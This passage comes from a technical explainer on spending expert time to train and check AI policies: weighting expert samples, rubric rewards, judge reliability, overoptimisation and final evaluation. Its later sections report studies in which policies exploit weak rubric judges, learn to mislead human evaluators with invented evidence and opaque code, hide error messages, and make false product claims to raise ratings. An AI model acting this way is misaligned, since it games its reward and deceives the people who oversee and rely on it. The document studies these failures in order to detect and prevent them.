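The corrections are valid only if the expert's cases represent the large set. Suppose hard questions make up 10% of the total but half of the physician's cases, and the AI is too lenient by 30 points on hard questions and 5 on easy ones. The plain average of the physician's cases gives a bias of 17.5 points, while weighting the two groups by their true shares gives the correct figure of 7.5. Xia and colleagues include such weights for cases in which the expert judged responses from a different model. Having the expert judge a random sample of the current policy's responses is simpler because it requires no weights.

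The corrected rate also doesn't show which of the answers, about 12%, the AI judge wrongly approved. To find those, the team has to send more cases to the expert or teach the judge to recognise them.

### Splitting expert time between full answers and quick comparisons

Experts can also make quicker judgements themselves. A physician might need ten minutes to work out the correct diagnosis but only two to decide which of two AI diagnoses is closer to the truth. With 1,000 minutes, she could make 100 full diagnoses, or 60 diagnoses and 200 comparisons.

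Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, worked out how to divide such a budget between full answers and comparisons. In their analysis, full answers are essential. Without them, an estimate based on AI labels and comparisons can stay wrong however much data the team collects, because a comparison can pick the better of two diagnoses when both are wrong. Comparisons are worth buying if they add enough information for their price. The method also uses what is already known about each case to decide what to buy, so that the expensive full answers go where they reduce uncertainty most.

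This seems to contradict Banerjee and colleagues, whose mixtures failed, but Dong and colleagues give each kind of label a separate role in the calculation instead of treating them all as equal. They also studied the simpler problem of estimating a quantity, such as the relationship between cautious wording and politeness. Nobody has yet shown that the same division is best for training a policy.

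### Cases that should still reach the expert

If an AI judge handles most cases, the expert's time should go to its likely mistakes. The judge's own uncertainty is an incomplete guide to these, because some of its worst errors are confident ones. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, therefore estimate the error from outside. They ask several other language models about the same comparison and calculate

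$$s = \bar q\,(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\bar q)\,\hat p^2$$

where $\hat p$ is the judge's probability that the person prefers the first response and $\bar q$ is the average probability from the other models. Three cases show the effect:

| Case | Judge's probability | Other models' average | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is confident and agrees | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Everyone is unsure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
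| The judge is confident and the others disagree | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.57 |

The method also gives priority to people whose preferences the AI labels represent badly. Under the team's main setting, a case from someone whose labels score 0.7, where 1 is perfect, counts about 2.5 times as much as an equally doubtful case from someone at 0.9. In a medical project, the same rule could direct more of the physicians' time to children or to patients with rare diseases, if the AI judge does worse on those cases.

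Ding and colleagues used true labels for 20% of the comparisons and AI labels for the rest. This closed 75 to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. However, the study used profiles with synthetic preferences instead of real people, and took the profiles' answers from a data set.

These studies suggest the following rules for sending cases to the expert:

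- Send a random sample from every round of training. It measures the AI judge's current bias, which can change as the policy finds new ways to please the judge. With the disagreement rates in the medical example, 200 cases per round would measure the bias with a standard error of about 2.5 points.
- Send cases on which the judge is confident and other models disagree with it. Use models from different developers, since related models are more likely to make the same mistake.
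- Send cases in which an error could do serious harm, such as any answer that gives a dose, even if all the models agree.
- Send behaviour unlike anything an expert has judged before, especially when the reward model gives it a high score.
- Send extra cases from any group of users or type of question for which the random sample reveals a high error rate.
- Keep back cases that a program can check.
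- Record why each case went to the expert, so that the random sample stays separate from the rest.

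## Having experts write scoring rubrics that a model applies

In the methods so far, the expert judges behaviour that the agent has already produced. The expert can also write a *rubric* for each task in advance, listing what a good response must contain and which faults it must avoid. During training, an AI judge checks every response the policy writes against this rubric. Because the rubric is written for the task and not for one system's answer, it stays usable when the policy changes. But it covers only what the expert anticipated, and the policy can develop other faults during training.

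One medical experiment discussed below used 12,519 prompts, 16 responses to each and five passes through the data, which makes about a million responses. At ten minutes each, an expert would need 167,000 hours to rate them all. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) report in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* that a clinician took 17.7 minutes to write a rubric. At that rate, writing rubrics for all the prompts would take about 3,700 hours. That is slightly more than the 3,333 hours for the 20,000 ratings in the earlier example, and a reward model trained on those ratings could also score a million responses. The advantages of rubrics over a reward model are that the team can reuse them for its next policy and that anyone can read why a response scored as it did.

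### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for a fault. The judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if the criterion holds for the response and to 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the marks as follows:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

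Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks about ibuprofen for back pain. A physician writes three criteria:

- +5: warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding.
- +3: suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist about another painkiller.
- −4: gives a dose of ibuprofen as if it were safe.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, uses a different formula. It adds up the points for the criteria a response meets, including the negative ones, and divides by the total positive points available.

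| Response | Formula above | HealthBench's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Warns of bleeding, but gives a dose | 5/12 | 1/8 |
| Warns of bleeding, gives no dose | 9/12 | 5/8 |
| Blank | 4/12 | 0 |

For any one prompt, each score is a linear function of the other (here $R = (8S+4)/12$, where $S$ is HealthBench's score and $R$ is the other). Group relative policy optimisation uses only the relative scores within a group, so it computes the same update from either. Averages over many prompts differ, however, and when Mahmoud and colleagues scored one untrained model both ways on HealthBench, they got 21% and 47%.

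With these weights, a response that warns the patient and then gives a dangerous dose also scores higher than a blank one. If the physician thinks such a response is worse than no answer, the dangerous dose needs a weight of more than 5.

### How far physicians agree about HealthBench

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for them, roughly ten per conversation, and a language model uses these criteria to grade responses. To check whether the model grades as physicians would, OpenAI also had physicians grade responses on 34 *consensus criteria*, which apply to many conversations.

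*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks, from 186 of the project's 262 physicians. Usually two physicians had marked the same response on the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. This is more disagreement than it seems, because the physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time. By OpenAI's own measure, agreement between physicians ranged from 55 to 75%, and so did agreement between physicians and GPT-4.1.

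Differences in how strictly physicians graded accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the marks, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 82% depended on the particular case. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on the borderline ones. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, but medical uncertainty made no difference. A team can therefore prevent some disputes by adding missing details, such as the patient's age or medication, to the prompt before anyone writes a rubric. The effect is small, because missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

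### Letting a model write the rubric

Experts would have even less to do if a model could write the rubrics too. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave a language model a question and a reference answer and had it write 7 to 20 criteria. For a question about a patient with dangerously acidic blood, the rubric gave 5 points for the right formula for the bicarbonate needed, 5 for recommending about 150 units in the first four hours, and 4 for explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first.

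They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. When using the rubrics, the judge read all the criteria and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10.

| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge's mark, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| AI judge's mark, by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
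| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, from reference answers | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' own on a test scored with physicians' rubrics. They needed the reference answers to do this, which suggests that an expert can write or approve one good answer and leave the criteria to a model. But any mistake in the reference then becomes a criterion, and the policy loses points for recommending a different but equally safe treatment. The team also used GPT-4o-mini to give the rewards and to evaluate the trained policies, so a policy that had learned to get high grades from that model without giving better answers would still have scored well on the test.

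Shah and colleagues estimate that a clinician's rubric costs about $29.50 and a model's about 2 cents. In their study, 20 clinicians wrote rubrics for scoring an AI system's notes of medical appointments, and each of the 823 cases got rubrics from two of them. In the first four experiments, the clinicians agreed more with each other than with the model. In the later experiments, a model's rubric and a clinician's ranked the notes about as similarly as two clinicians' rubrics did. The rank correlations were 0.42 to 0.46, which means that, ties aside, two rubrics put about 72% of pairs of notes in the same order. But by then the median note scored about 95%, which left little difference to rank, and Shah and colleagues accept that this explains part of the convergence. The study comes from the company that makes the AI system.

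Difficult professional tasks take experts far longer. For *ProfBench* (2025), annotators with doctorates, MBAs or similar experience spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, including inventing it, writing 15 to 60 criteria and marking three responses. At $95 an hour, that is $950 to $1,900 per task. Reviewers judged that 41% of the criteria needed improvement, so even a well-qualified author's first draft needs checking.

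When models write rubrics, they do worst at including requirements that the instruction leaves unstated. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of responses in which the worse one often looked better, for instance because it was longer or more confident. AI judges picked the better response 27 percentage points more often with human rubrics than with rubrics they had written from the instruction alone, and more computing did not close the gap. The models often left out criteria that a person would know to include, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for the elderly. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports a similar weakness in medicine, where models missed the fine clinical detail of human rubrics. Showing the model human rubrics for similar questions helped. The gap in *RubricBench* is much larger than the one Gunjal and colleagues found, probably because the *RubricBench*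 test contains only hard cases and gives the model no reference answer.

Automatic methods for writing rubrics are still improving. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) have a model write several rubrics and keep the one that best separates good responses from bad. The model then adds missing requirements to that rubric and removes shallow ones. On five tests, the resulting scores agreed with those from expert rubrics 9% better than the best earlier automatic method's scores did.

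### What a policy learns from a weak judge

A rubric gives reliable scores only if the model applying it judges accurately. For both medicine and science, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as a cheap, weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three more capable models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

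Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. For example, if the criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and all three members reject only the 3-point one, the rate is 30%.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
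| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The clearer sign of exploitation is that the weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. The starting levels alone don't show it, because if a policy meets few criteria and its judge credits one in ten by mistake, many of its credits will be wrong. On HealthBench, which has different rubrics and a different judge, the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%, while the one trained with the strong judge ended at 31.6%. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge to about the same extent, so the problem isn't confined to small models. Each result comes from a single training run.

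The panel's verdict is not an expert judgement either. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 marks per field, using a measure where 100 is perfect agreement. Panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong judge scored 80, and the weak judge scored only slightly lower, at 75 to 76. The responses came from older models that had not been trained against these judges, so a judge that looks acceptable in this check may do much worse once a policy has trained against it.

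The team sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds of error. One criterion in its data requires a response to state that, in pregnancy, plasma increases more than red blood cells and so dilutes the blood. It can illustrate all three:

- *Partial credit for a compound criterion* (36% of cases). The response mentions the increase in plasma but not the dilution, and the judge accepts half the requirement as the whole.
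- *Treating the implicit as explicit* (35%). The response mentions that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge supplies the explanation itself.
- *Imprecise matching* (29%). The response discusses changes to the blood in pregnancy, and the judge accepts the right topic in place of the right claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same. Clearer criteria should therefore help with either judge.

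The team also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. It had the policy write responses with the rubric in its instructions, then compared the probability the policy assigned to those responses with and without the rubric. The two probabilities converge as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak judge, they stopped converging within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the judge's own score kept rising.

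### Credit for content that isn't there

A judge can also give credit when the response does none of what the criterion requires. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives an example in which a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a heart stent and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

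To measure this, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82% of the edited responses, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 70%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted only generic remarks, the two judges credited 93% and 95%. Some edits may have left traces of the required content, but removing the evidence for a criterion clearly had far too little effect.

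A single grading error can reverse a training update. Suppose the model scores four responses 4, 5, 6 and 8, but wrongly gives the third response 3 points for asking a question it never asked. The average is 5.75, so the update makes that response more likely. With the correct score of 3, the average is 5 and the update makes it less likely.

Fan and Yoon have the judge score each criterion on whether the response meets it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest of the three scores counts. The full method, which also revises the rubrics, improved accuracy on a test of medical research questions by 6 to 20 percentage points over ordinary rubric training.

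### Faults that the rubric doesn't mention

Even a perfect judge can't deduct points for a fault that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the original model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original on 78%. It also rated the responses from 1 to 7:

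| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Responses had become almost three times as long. A likely reason is that these model-written rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to things a response should contain and only 9% to errors it should avoid. Suppose an extra sentence has a 30% chance of meeting a 3-point criterion and a 10% chance of being false. If no criterion covers false statements, adding the sentence raises the score by 0.9 points on average. The penalty for a false statement would have to exceed 9 points for the sentence to lower the expected score. A single yes-or-no criterion against false statements also deducts its points only once, so further false statements don't lower the score.

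Compared with the weak judge, the strong judge cut the fall in overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four fifths in science, but the panel still preferred the original models. This comparison depends more on the panel than the earlier one did, because the team had checked the panel against experts only on single criteria. The panel also had instructions to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Experts might have valued the extra completeness more.

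Physicians' rubrics are better balanced, with 22.5% of HealthBench's weight on errors to avoid. Models seem poor at predicting such errors. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the model-written criteria about pitfalls, the model they trained scored exactly the same. They suggest that writing useful pitfall criteria requires human intuition and expertise.

### Revising rubrics during training

It is easier to list a policy's faults after they have appeared in its output. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports with citations, and revised the scoring rubrics throughout training. At each step, a second model read several of the policy's reports on the same question, along with the sources the policy had found. It then proposed new criteria, both for strengths the rubric did not yet cover and for faults. For example, when the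 policy copied passages word for word to make its citations match perfectly, a negative criterion could penalise the copying.

To keep the list short, the program dropped any new criterion on which all the reports scored the same, then kept the ones whose scores varied most. The original criteria, which a model had written after a web search, stayed in use. Training with the revised list scored up to 2 points higher on average than training with the original criteria alone, and the gap widened as training went on. No expert took part, and the gain is modest for a system that writes new criteria at every step.

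The rule of keeping the criteria whose scores vary most would be risky in medicine. With yes-or-no scoring, a criterion that half of 16 responses meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, while a criterion for an error that occurs in one of the 16 has a standard deviation of 0.24. The rule could therefore drop a criterion for a rare but dangerous error and keep one for a common matter of style. A team should exempt safety criteria from the rule.

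Revising a rubric can also lower its standard to suit the policy. Fan and Yoon guard against this by allowing only changes that clarify the original requirement, such as replacing "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". They accept a change only if it makes the judge agree more closely with reference judgements on held-out cases.

### Using limited expert hours

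With few expert hours, a team can have models write the drafts and ask experts to supply knowledge, find faults and check results:

1. Have the expert write or approve a good answer to each task, and let a model draft criteria from it. Before looking at any of the policy's responses, the expert corrects the draft and adds the requirements that go without saying. Zhang and colleagues' annotators worked without seeing responses so that these would not influence the criteria.
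2. Put one observable requirement in each criterion, as the human-written rubrics in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) do. Split "recommends a scan and explains why" in two, and write "states" or "asks" instead of "considers".
3. Then show the expert several of the policy's responses and ask what is wrong with them. Add these faults as negative criteria, and check the weights by scoring a few responses, including a blank one.
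4. Have the expert pick the best and the worst response, and let the judge score each three times. Shah and colleagues accepted a rubric only if the lowest score for the best response was above the highest score for the worst. Only 3,060 of their 5,797 rubrics passed.
5. Delete the required content from some responses and check that the credit disappears. If it doesn't, reword the criterion or use a better judge.
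6. During training, send the expert a sample of the criteria for which the policy has just begun to earn credit. Wrong credits matter more than missed ones, because the policy can learn to collect them.
7. After each round, have experts compare some new responses with older ones without seeing the rubric. If they prefer the older ones while the score is rising, ask them why and turn the reasons into criteria. Then rescore the old responses with the revised rubric before training continues.

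A team with 200 expert hours could spend 120 of them on writing 400 rubrics at 18 minutes each, 30 on the tests before training, and 50 on reading 300 responses at ten minutes each during training. A panel of models can read many more responses and help choose which ones the experts see, but it shouldn't replace the experts in the last step, where its preferences are least tested.

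## Checking that the trained policy satisfies the expert and not only the training signal

A policy can earn a high score in training and still disappoint the expert. This can happen in three ways:

- The reward model gives high scores to behaviour unlike anything it learned from, and the expert would disagree.
- The expert approves of bad work, through haste or because part of the work is out of sight.
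- The expert's standard changes, or other experts apply a different one.

A team can tell these failures apart by tracking three measures during training: the reward model's score, the expert's ordinary rating, and a slow review in which an expert has more time and information.

| Failure | Reward model's score | Ordinary rating | Slow review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model misjudges new behaviour | Rises | Stalls or falls | Stalls or falls |
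| Expert approves of bad work | Rises | Rises | Stalls or falls |
| Standards differ or change | Rises | Depends on who rates, and when | Experts still disagree |

Ordinary ratings alone can't reveal a misled expert, because they rise along with the reward model's score.

### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when optimisation against a reward model goes too far. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label comparisons instead. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a language model against the smaller models using reinforcement learning and *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ responses and the one the reward model scores highest is kept.

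Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The teacher's score then followed these curves, with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted separately for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, and the curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, picking the best of about 150 responses gives $d = 2$ and the peak gain of 0.8. Picking the best of 22,000 gives $d = 3$ and a gain of only 0.6, although the reward model scores the response picked from 22,000 higher. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve with $n$ up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to 60,000.

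With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Above that number, more data and larger reward models both raised the teacher's score. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more.

The KL penalty helped less in these runs than its usual justification suggests. It didn't improve the teacher's score at any given distance from the starting policy, and only made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending training early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

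Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall in the teacher's score. If the reward model's score were the teacher's score plus bell-curve noise of equal variance, half of any predicted gain would be real, and the teacher's score would keep rising, but more slowly. A fall requires a worse kind of error, such as one that grows as responses become less familiar.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting policy and $M$ the number of comparisons, the gain in true reward satisfies

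$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among responses and $p$ is the chance that any given response is relevant to a new prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise this ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons extend the useful distance by at most 2.3.

By the formula, going from 20,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises the ceiling only from 4.6 to 5.1 standard deviations when $p = 1$. When $p = 0.001$, where judgements seldom carry over between prompts, the ceiling rises from 2.7 to 3.5. Either improvement would cost an extra $2.85 million at the price assumed earlier of $15.83 per judgement.

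To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of a human teacher and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. A curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted the peak gains closely, but a plain $\ln M$ did almost as well and sometimes slightly better. The exact shape is therefore uncertain, but a straight line fitted badly, which is good evidence that the gains grow slowly. The theory assumes that the team chooses its comparisons without knowing which responses are good, so its limit doesn't apply to a team that collects new judgements of its improved policy.

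### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes people worse at spotting its errors. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training a policy on a reward model of human judgements. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other task was to write a program. The researchers knew which outputs were correct in both tasks.

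For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could refer to the text. For the programs, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them whether an output came from the model before or after training. The last two columns show how often they accepted a wrong output, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

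| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model of general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed, but 71 to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task and signal, made more mistakes after the model was trained. The result therefore wasn't due to a few gullible people. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, because the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

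The trained model invented more plausible evidence and kept its arguments consistent. Its programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the evaluator wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of them but failed the evaluator's first test. Wen and colleagues note that spot checks may miss this problem, because a developer who reads a few outputs can be misled in the same way.

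In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the training set-up. The program had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the passage. Training could therefore teach the model only to sound right, not to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

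In a rerun, both models had the full passage, a newer language model was used, and a few other details changed. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the reward rose. When the passages were cut again but the newer model was kept, accuracy stayed near chance but still didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result was fragile. The rerun covered only one of the three set-ups and involved no human evaluators.

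*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* is a version of the critique that includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that a reward model that can't see the passage is realistic, because people with limited time can't check long documents either. The argument has some force for expert work, since a physician who rates an answer without the patient's record is in much the same position as that reward model.

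The human measurements remain valid for the models that Wen and colleagues tested, but the critique limits how widely they apply. They show what can happen when the policy can't find the truth and the judge can't check it, but they don't show that ordinary training on careful judgements has the same effect. The practical lesson is to give the policy, the reward model and the expert the same evidence.

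### Faults that stay out of sight

An expert who sees only part of what a policy does can end up rewarding it for hiding its mistakes, even if the expert reasons carefully about everything on the screen. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages.

Suppose a working installation is worth 10 and a failed one with a visible error is worth 0. A failed one with a hidden error is worth −1, because the user will waste time finding the fault. A clean log can mean success or a hidden error. A user who sees one and thinks success 70% likely values the attempt at

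$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 6.7$$

A failure therefore scores 6.7 if the agent hides the error and 0 if it doesn't. Hiding the error would be worthwhile unless the user thought success was less than about 9% likely.

Collecting more judgements doesn't help, because they all contain the same mistake. Lang and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited comparisons, a policy that falls short for this reason must show at least one of two behaviours: *deceptive inflation*, where its work looks better than it is, or *overjustification*, where it spends effort on looking good, for instance by filling the log with details to reassure a suspicious user. Their proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the user. Given what the user saw and believed, the program can sometimes correct for the missing information, but in other cases no amount of feedback is enough to determine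 what the user wants.

Raters can be misled by what they cannot see, as with the simulated robot hand that only appeared to hold the object. When they rate advice, they often cannot see its future results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings that a simulated customer gave at the end of each conversation. Satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell below zero, so the customer would have done better to buy nothing. One assistant told a customer who needed an 8K television that two models had that resolution, when neither did.

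Liang and colleagues address this by simulating what happens after the purchase and showing the result to the evaluator before asking for a rating. The simulation can help even if it contains errors, as long as the assistant's claims don't influence it. With this change, satisfaction and real value rose together. In most of the evidence, a language model plays the customer, but they also report better outcomes and higher satisfaction in a study with people.

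*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the language of the responses. After training, over 80% of responses got the top rating, an increase of 48%. In the shopping test, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead.

A medical team can use closed cases in place of a simulation. The physician rates the model's advice after seeing the later test results and the final diagnosis, which were not given to the model. The physician should still judge whether the advice was reasonable given what the model had, since good advice sometimes precedes a bad outcome.

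### Experts who disagree

Experts sometimes disagree even when they all have enough time and information. Under the simple model of disagreement used earlier, a GDPval expert was right about 82% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would match a single expert's answers at most about 82% of the time. If a reward model matches them much more often on such judgements, the team should check whether the test cases were unusually easy or had leaked into the training data.

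Training can also turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. In the earlier example of lawyers who disagree about contracts, suppose 60% prefer the protective kind and 40% the kind that both sides will sign. The Bradley–Terry model fits this with a reward difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If the starting model writes both kinds equally often and the KL penalty has $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio after training is

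$$e^{0.41/0.1} \approx 58 \text{ to } 1$$

The policy then writes the protective contract 98% of the time. The reward model is accurate about the lawyers' opinions, but two in five lawyers will dislike nearly everything the policy writes. The team can avoid this by asking the user which kind of contract they want, or by stating the intended kind in the instructions to both the policy and the experts.

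High agreement can also be misleading. Casper, Davies and colleagues note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that OpenAI selected evaluators partly because they agreed with its researchers. A group selected this way will agree more than the profession as a whole. A team should therefore report results separately for different groups of experts, such as hospital doctors and general practitioners.

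The team can detect a shift in one expert's standard by having the expert repeat a fixed set of old comparisons. If the expert gives the same answer on 45 of 50 after a week but only 35 of 50 after six months, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The team should then compare new and old policies in the same session rather than comparing this month's scores with last year's.

### A procedure for checking

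The checks need expert time, so the team should set it aside before training begins:

1. Reserve about a tenth of the expert budget, along with a set of prompts that training will never use.
2. At each checkpoint, show experts pairs of responses, one from the current policy and one from the starting model. Put them in random order without labels, and let each expert see a prompt only once.
3. Before the experts answer, record the reward model's prediction for each pair. Compare the predicted win rate with the actual one.
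4. Pass a random sample of the pairs to other experts for a slow review. Give them the source files, the agent's full log, search tools and, where possible, the eventual outcome. Don't show them the first verdict.
5. Stop or continue according to a rule written in advance.
6. Test the chosen policy once more on fresh prompts. Include experts whose judgements played no part in training, in case the policy has learned to please particular people.

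A suitable rule might be to stop if the predicted win rate exceeds the actual one by more than 10 points, if the actual rate fails to rise at two checkpoints in a row, or if slow reviews overturn more than twice as many verdicts as at the first checkpoint. Any fault that the team has declared unacceptable should also stop training. Suppose the results are as follows, with 200 comparisons and 30 slow reviews at each checkpoint:

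| Checkpoint | Predicted win rate | Actual win rate | Verdicts overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% | 3 of 30 |
| 2 | 68% | 65% | 4 of 30 |
| 3 | 75% | 70% | 10 of 30 |
| 4 | 82% | 68% | 11 of 30 |

Checkpoint 3 has the best ordinary ratings, but the rule stops training there because the slow reviewers now overturn a third of the verdicts. Without the slow reviews, the team would have continued to checkpoint 4, where the reward model's scores are also 14 points too high. The team should go back to checkpoint 2, find out what the ordinary ratings missed, and collect better judgements before resuming training.

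### How many comparisons a final test needs

Near a win rate of 50%, the 95% interval for 400 independent comparisons is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{400}} \approx \pm 4.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

Halving the interval takes four times as many comparisons. The costs below assume ten minutes per comparison at $95 an hour.

| Comparisons | 95% interval | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
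| 100 | ±9.8 points | 17 | $1,600 |
| 200 | ±6.9 points | 33 | $3,200 |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | 67 | $6,300 |
| 1,600 | ±2.5 points | 267 | $25,300 |

With 400 comparisons, a policy that truly wins 55% of the time has only about an even chance of showing a clear lead. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 780 comparisons. Each comparison should also use a different prompt. If the team uses 100 prompts four times each, and the verdicts on a prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 400 comparisons give only as much information as about 210 independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval widens from about ±4.9 to ±6.8 points.

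The final test needs fresh prompts because the winning checkpoint was chosen partly by luck. If five checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2.5 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average.

A win rate also gives little information about rare harms. If 60 slow reviews find no dangerous advice, the true rate could still be as high as 5%. To bring that limit below 1%, the team needs about 300 reviews with no such case. Searching for these cases deliberately, for example by writing prompts that are likely to produce a wrong dose, takes less expert time.

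Suppose a slow review takes 40 minutes. For the smaller project in the earlier examples, five checkpoint tests of this size and a final test with 400 comparisons and 60 slow reviews would then take about 370 hours. This would cost $35,000, or 11% of the $317,000 for training judgements. The project can add the judgements from each checkpoint test to the training data once that test is over, as long as the final test uses different prompts.

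### Help for the expert

A slow review works only if the expert can find the errors. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with unlimited time. Three kinds of assistance might help experts find more of these errors.

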